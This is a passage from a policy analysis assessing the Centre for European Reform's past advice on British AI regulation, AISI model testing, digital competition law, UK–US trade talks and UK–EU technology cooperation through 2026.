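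Clarity would be the greater benefit. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model cannot be certain that the Commission will leave it alone, whereas a fixed British threshold would settle the matter. But the number of training operations is a rough measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss some capable models, which is partly why the Commission has discretion. Developers also keep building bigger models, so a threshold that catches a handful of them one year may catch dozens a few years later. Britain would have to keep changing it, which would remove some of the certainty Meyers wanted.

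Meyers also suggested that Britain treat compliance with EU technical standards as compliance with its own law. That would have spared companies duplicate work, but it would also have let European standards bodies write much of the British rulebook.

### Who should test the models

In 2024 AISI tested models itself. Labour planned to make developers share the results of their own tests with AISI, under independent oversight, and Meyers approved of the plan. The AI Act uses the same method, with developers examining their own models and the authorities supervising.

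He gave three reasons. One was that, although nobody yet knew how to test AI reliably, developers were more likely than a public regulator to understand what might go wrong. That is plausible, but a developer that understands a risk may still prefer to keep quiet about it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

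Meyers also argued that Britain and the EU were both short of people with AI skills, and that supervision would need fewer of them than testing. He thought it would also make it easier to share work with the American AI Safety Institute, which he described as another supervisor. Despite the shortage, AISI had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026. The American institute also went beyond supervision, testing an Anthropic model jointly with AISI in November 2024.

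Finally, he thought the EU's method was more proportionate, because developers would hand over less information and would have to reduce risks but not eliminate them. Of all his advice, this most obviously suits large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, which were both corporate members of the CER when it published the 2023 brief. His point is still reasonable with regard to trade secrets. But a supervisor that sees less information has to rely more on the developer's word, and he assumes in his argument from knowledge that the developer knows more to begin with.

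### What Labour did

Labour has so far done almost the reverse of what Meyers advised. It has passed no law on powerful models, and AISI still tests them itself.

In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name and joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which 66 other countries had endorsed. It also shelved its AI bill after protests from developers, most of them American. *In transatlantic trade talks, the EU must keep digital policy off the table* (Meyers, 2025) said all three moves looked "rather superficial". Because the government had recently promised "comprehensive" AI legislation, Meyers inferred that the bill's delay was "only temporary" and that the government's position on substance had not changed.

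His description of the bill had changed, however. In 2024 he had praised a plan for developers to test their own models and share the results. In 2025 he described a bill that would have made them hand their models to AISI for testing, the arrangement he had argued against. The government never published a draft, so it is unclear which version it shelved.

He was right about AISI. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that its scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that ministers had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before release, which suggests that Britain could have lost it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of any power to stop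 a dangerous development.

By December 2026 the government had still not introduced the AI bill he had predicted. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that year, proposed an international agreement on AI safety called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), promises no AI bill. When MPs asked about one the same day, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. If the government waited until then to introduce a bill, it would do so at about the time the EU's postponed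 high-risk duties begin.

Some powers may come sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment that would help it investigate how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If she is right, Britain could gain the access it lacks through a cybersecurity law. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully address AI's wider challenges.

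Meyers seems to have judged the substance of AI rules better than their timing. Burnham wants developers to be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, which is close to what Meyers called "broadly sensible" in the AI Act. But 17 months after Meyers wrote that the delay was temporary, these measures are still requests rather than requirements.

### Has lighter regulation brought investment?

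The best evidence against the CER's position is AI companies' investment in Britain. OpenAI chose London in 2023 for its first office outside the United States. Around President Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment. The introduction to the UK in a Changing Europe report suggests that Britain's flexible approach has "seemingly been rewarded", and Ross concludes that AI is the one part of technology policy in which Britain has truly gained from Brexit.

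Munchau (2026) is more emphatic in *Rejoining the EU would throttle Britain's AI industry*. He reports that British AI companies raised €12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than those in the whole EU, and says that AI succeeded "precisely because the UK chose regulatory divergence". He argues that if Britain rejoined, it would have to accept the AI Act in full, and much of this investment would become obsolete.

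The figures are impressive, but they don't show that regulation was the cause. Britain was strong in AI before it diverged from the EU. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, while Britain was still a member state. In 2024 Meyers used an estimate of about 3,000 British AI companies with combined revenues of £10 billion a year, but it came from a 2022 government study that predates the white paper. To link the later investment to regulation, one would want to know whether Britain's share of European AI investment rose as the AI Act took shape, but Munchau gives only a total for a single half-year.

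The Act also gives investors less reason to prefer Britain than he implies, because it binds British companies that sell in the EU, wherever their data centres are. Much of the £31 billion was for data centres and computing equipment, whose location depends more on electricity, land and planning permission than on the Act. The figure was also a total of announced plans, which companies can scale back.

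Munchau's other examples point to causes besides regulation. The French developer Mistral, which is subject to the AI Act, raised some $3 billion in September 2026, roughly a fifth of his half-year figure for Britain. He also notes that the American AI industry had invested more than $500 billion in 2026 by the time he wrote. That is a different measure from money raised by start-ups, but the gap is so large that access to capital must matter far more than the difference between British and EU rules.

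His warning about rejoining also concerns a remote prospect. In *Brejoin?*, the CER's director, Grant (2026), rates the chance of the UK rejoining within ten years as slim. If it did rejoin, British companies that sell in the EU would find much of the AI Act familiar.

Divergence from EU rules probably helps some companies, above all those that build AI for British employers, banks and hospitals and have no plans to sell in Europe. They avoid the EU's duties on high-risk AI entirely. The EU has not yet applied these duties to anyone, so the advantage so far is that the companies need not prepare for them and investors need not guess when they will start. Meyers had this advantage in mind in 2024 when he advised Labour not to regulate every company that uses AI. If it turns out to be large, it will count against the CER's general claim that divergence brings Britain little, but in favour of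 its specific advice on AI.

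## Competition rules, American pressure and cooperation with the EU

Britain has diverged less on competition than on AI, because its law for large online platforms differs from the EU's DMA mainly in method. The CER liked the British method but worried in 2022 that Britain would adopt it too late.

### A fixed list or case-by-case rules

The DMA sets one list of obligations and bans for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. The Commission does not have to prove that a banned practice harmed competition in a particular case. Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA instead investigates a company first and then writes rules specifically for it.

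| | EU (DMA) | Britain (2024 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Mainly those above set thresholds for size and number of users | Large companies that the CMA finds have entrenched power in a digital activity |
| What they must do | Follow the same list | Follow requirements the CMA writes for each company |
| Can they plead benefits to users? | Hardly ever | Yes, if the benefits outweigh the harm |
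| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeat offences | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover |

For example, the DMA requires Apple to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for failing to do so. The CMA could not yet impose the same requirement under the new Act because it was still deciding whether Apple met the Act's test. Once it had decided, it could choose a different remedy for Britain, or none.

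In its May 2022 article on digital competition, the Centre for European Reform described the DMA as relatively inflexible and aimed mostly at a "motley collection of existing problems". It expected British codes of conduct to last longer, because they would set principles and the CMA could adapt them to each company. The Commission had first proposed something closer to the British approach, but met too much opposition.

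### The 2022 warning

Boris Johnson's government had just delayed the British law. The Centre for European Reform warned that start-ups might prefer to grow in the EU, and that British consumers would become "jealous onlookers" while Europeans got a fairer deal. It added that if the United States reformed its own law, it would be more likely to copy the DMA than the British proposals.

The article proposed that the CMA stop waiting for Parliament and use a power it already had, the market investigation. Such investigations had broken up the company that owned Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted airports, and had made banks share customer data with start-ups. They normally took 18 months, so one that began in mid-2022 could finish before the platforms had to comply with the DMA.

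The CMA opened a market investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming in November 2022. Apple challenged it in court, which delayed it for most of 2023, and the CMA did not publish its final report until March 2025. By then the new Act was in force, and the CMA left the main remedies to its powers under that Act. The CER's timetable did not allow for litigation, a large omission when the targets are among the richest companies in the world.

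The article was right that Britain would fall behind the EU. Gatekeepers had to comply with the DMA from March 2024. The CMA gained its new powers in January 2025 and made its first designation that October, covering Google's search business. Apple's and Google's mobile platforms followed later that month. In January 2026 the CMA proposed detailed requirements for Google search, including a way for publishers to keep their content out of Google's AI summaries.

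There is less evidence of the predicted damage. British WhatsApp users did miss out in July 2026, when ChatGPT returned to the service only in the European Economic Area. But iPhone owners in the EU lost the new Siri, which Apple blames on the DMA, and investment figures for British AI companies show no sign of start-ups leaving for the EU. The CER expected American reforms to follow the EU's model, but Congress never passed them.

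### Microsoft and Activision

Meyers had once urged the CMA to be bold, but by July 2025 he was explaining its caution. He traced some of the pressure on it to 2023, when it tried to block Microsoft's purchase of the video game company Activision. The European Commission had been willing to approve the purchase with conditions. Many people concluded that Britain was "punching above its weight" by obstructing a global deal.

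Meyers describes the deal as on track for approval in the United States. When the CMA announced its decision, however, the American competition authority was suing to stop the purchase, and it lost in court only later. According to a progress report annexed to the CER's *EU-UK relations* (2026), "minor changes" eventually satisfied both the CMA and the Commission. In fact, Microsoft had to sell the French publisher Ubisoft the cloud-streaming rights to Activision's games outside the European Economic Area. A British regulator had therefore changed the deal for most of the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain is too small a market to matter. The intervention did, however, harm the CMA politically.

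Meyers also contrasted the CMA's mild proposals for Google with American and European efforts to break the company up. That contrast weakened in September 2025, when an American judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

He doubted that Donald Trump's election explained the CMA's restraint, since Britain had considered a more targeted approach since at least 2019. That history explains the design of the law better than it explains how the CMA has used it, because ministers were pressing regulators to help economic growth. In January 2025 they replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, recalls accusations that Keir Starmer's government was jeopardising regulation to look friendly to business.

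### What Britain gave Washington, and what it got

In July 2025, shortly after Trump had threatened the EU with tariffs of 30 per cent, Meyers told readers in Brussels that Britain had given up little and gained little in its trade deal with the United States. Meyers was answering those who might see the deal as a reason for the EU to soften its digital laws.

He thought London had done "an impressive job dressing up independent policy decisions as concessions". Besides the AI decisions, his main examples were online safety and tax. Britain's Online Safety Act was in many ways stricter than the EU's Digital Services Act, which also regulates harmful content. But ministers had softened complaints about free speech by presenting the British act as a law against paedophiles and terrorists. Britain had also kept its digital services tax despite pressure from Trump's advisers. The tax takes 2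 per cent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users.

The deal of 8 May 2025 was an agreement in principle, mostly about goods. Britain still faced a general tariff of 10 per cent, and tariff relief for its cars, steel and aerospace depended on further talks. On digital trade, the two governments said only that they intended to "advance toward an agreement". Canada withdrew its own digital tax to restart trade talks, but Trump threatened it with higher tariffs anyway.

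Near the start of the article, Meyers writes that Britain's concessions helped London to secure the deal, but he later writes that it is unclear whether they played any significant role. The later view fits the contents of the deal better.

The UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal further tested his argument. In this informal memorandum of September 2025, the two governments agreed to work together on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI, and to align their AI policies. Kirkwood writes that it fell through almost immediately over food rules, online safety and digital taxes. Talks had restarted by February 2026 but remained stuck on online safety and tax, and companies had abandoned some of the investment pledged alongside the deal. Trump has since threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. In August 2026 Andy Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the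 British tax, though it reportedly aimed to replace it once there was a global solution.

Meyers was therefore right that concessions would not secure a lasting settlement, but he was less perceptive about what mattered to Washington. He inferred from Trump's tolerance of British policies that technology was "not especially high on his list of priorities", yet digital rules contributed to the failure of the next deal.

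His explanation of the calm over online safety was also soon out of date. The Act's main child-protection duties took effect a week after he wrote, and American criticism grew. In *EU-UK relations*, Bond (2026), the CER's deputy director, quotes the US National Security Strategy of November 2025 on "elite-driven, anti-democratic restrictions on core liberties" in Europe and the English-speaking world. He takes this to mean attempts to regulate American platforms and prevent hate speech. Britain's lighter rules on AI and competition had not made Washington more tolerant of its other digital laws.

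### Influence through standards and codes

The CER's alternative was for Britain to influence the EU's rules. In July 2024 Meyers recommended doing so through the technical standards that fill in the AI Act's details.

Developers of the most powerful models must, for instance, ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but the Act does not specify what level is adequate. A technical standard can do so by setting out specific measures and tests. Once the Commission approves a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the Act, so the people who write the standard decide much of what the Act means in practice. Meyers wanted the government to help through the AI Standards Hub, a coalition set up under the Conservatives to involve British experts in international standards.

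To show how far this influence could reach, he noted that 81 per cent of the standards set by CENELEC, the EU's electrical standards body, are identical to global ones. This is weak evidence that the EU leads the world, because CENELEC adopts many global standards as its own under a long-standing agreement with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Britain belongs to both bodies. For AI, though, Europeans have had to write more of the standards themselves, because existing global ones did not match the Act's legal duties.

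*EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists the development of AI standards in CEN and CENELEC among the areas where Britain and the EU cooperate. These bodies work by consensus, so it is difficult to tell how much British experts have influenced the standards. The standards have come late, which is one reason the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

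Codes of practice were meant to fill the gap until the standards for general-purpose models were ready. The Commission's AI Office first planned to have developers draft them with little outside input, then opened the process after pressure from civil society. Meyers urged British companies and AISI to take advantage of this.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose models included Marta Ziosi of Oxford and Nitarshan Rajkumar of Cambridge, who had earlier helped to set up AISI. They served as individuals and did not represent Britain. AISI's own contribution is less visible. Niestadt records that the EU and Britain have worked on shared ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI, which overlaps with the code's subject, and that they cooperate on safety through AISI and the AI Office. The code appeared in July 2025 without some of the onerous rules in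 earlier drafts, and Meyers suggested that the EU could present it to Washington as a win for American developers. He thought the Commission might have made many of the changes to protect European AI companies from paperwork, so British lobbying may have had little to do with them.

Meyers proposed that a British AI law should accept compliance with EU standards, but Britain has no AI law. British exporters can still use those standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

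### From a refusal to a digital partnership

In 2023 the EU had no interest in a technology council with Britain, but the Commission's contacts with British regulators soon became more regular. Niestadt reports that in May 2024 the Commission signed an arrangement with Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to support the enforcement of EU and British online safety laws. It provides for joint training, meetings of experts and studies on subjects such as protecting children. Britain and the EU had also held three formal dialogues on cybersecurity by December 2025, and Britain plans to host an outpost of the EU's AI computing network in Edinburgh.

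Britain has also cooperated with individual member states. In a joint statement carried by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, Britain and Germany promise to work more closely on AI safety, with AISI dealing directly with Germany's digital ministry.

Labour's wider "reset" with the EU at first added little on technology. The joint statement from the May 2025 summit did not mention digital policy, though a longer document, the Common Understanding, listed about 20 areas for cooperation, including competition cases. By February 2026 Bond thought the reset had lost momentum and blamed both sides. Labour had spent much of 2025 avoiding arguments with Eurosceptics, while some EU officials still seemed to want Britain to suffer for leaving. Talks on British access to an EU defence fund had collapsed after the EU asked for €6.5 billion up front, almost a tenth of Britain's annual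 defence budget.

Even agreements that met little opposition were slow. One that the CER followed would make it easier for the CMA and European competition authorities to work together on mergers and other cases. Negotiations began in 2023 and ended in October 2024, but member states did not authorise signature until November 2025, and neither side had ratified the agreement by February 2026. The CER cites the Activision dispute as proof that the agreement is needed. The agreement might have helped the regulators compare their reasoning earlier, but each would still have made its own decision.

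The second summit, in Brussels on 20 November 2026, produced more. Britain and the EU agreed to link their carbon markets, ease trade in food and create a visa scheme for young people, but they did not change the main post-Brexit trade agreement. Starmer had hoped to use its five-year review to get a much better deal, but the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) concludes that the agreement "functions effectively", despite certain barriers.

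The leaders also announced a digital partnership. According to Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, it could cover AI safety, quantum computing, digital wallets and secure communications, but details are still to come. Edwicker (2026), in *FAQ*, a summary for the pro-European campaign group Best for Britain, adds online safety and expects a launch in early 2027. The two sides also promised to promote safe and responsible AI before Britain takes over the G20 presidency that year, which could help Burnham's planned international agreement on AI.

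In their joint statement, Britain and the EU say they want to cooperate on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy". Britain therefore does not have to adopt the AI Act, and the EU does not have to consult Britain before changing it. The EU's partnership with Canada gives some idea of what to expect. In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), the plans for AI in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing consist of discussing policy and sharing good practice. A similar forum would give Britain much of what the EU refused it in 2023, but not a vote on EU rules.

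### Alignment and rejoining

On food, by contrast, Britain has accepted "dynamic alignment", meaning it changes its rules whenever the EU does. The same will apply to the linked carbon markets, where the Court of Justice has the last word on questions of EU law. In return, the Commission consults Britain early, as it does Norway, but Britain has no vote.

If Britain had accepted such terms for AI in 2024, it would have taken on the whole AI Act, including the duties on high-risk uses, and then had to wait while the EU decided whether to postpone those duties. Ministers object that their own approach is friendlier to innovation and easier to adapt as the technology changes. The Tech Prosperity Deal gives them another reason for caution, since they can hardly promise Washington to align AI policy and then copy a law it dislikes. Alignment can also cost money. Bond describes the EU's demand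 that Britain help fund the EU's poorer regions in exchange for access to parts of the single market.

The CER's own work partly supports the ministers' position. If exporters have to obey the AI Act anyway, alignment would mainly add duties for companies that sell only in Britain. This argument against alignment is weaker for the most powerful models, because nearly all their developers want to sell in Europe.

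Starmer said in January 2026 that Britain should consider closer alignment with the single market where this served the national interest, while ruling out a customs union and free movement. Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, had said he hoped Britain would rejoin the EU in his lifetime. As prime minister he has been more careful. Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UK-EU Summit*, declared an end to "a decade of drift and division" but mentioned neither rejoining nor AI.

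He has also said that he has nothing new to add to the reset before the next election, Rutter reports in *UK-EU Reset*. He plans a "national conversation" at home and informal discussions with the EU to help him decide what to put in Labour's next manifesto. Until then, cooperation on technology will probably go no further than the digital partnership.

The EU has its own reasons to wait. Bond cites a poll in which 58 per cent of British voters supported rejoining, but which also suggested that Nigel Farage's anti-EU party, Reform UK, would win the most seats in an election. Member states may not want to offer Britain much if the next government could undo it. University fees are a more immediate dispute. Rutter reports that member states want EU students to pay the same fees as British ones, and regard this as a condition of the whole November package, which the British government denies.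 The two sides have given themselves six months to settle it, so the digital partnership may begin before they agree.
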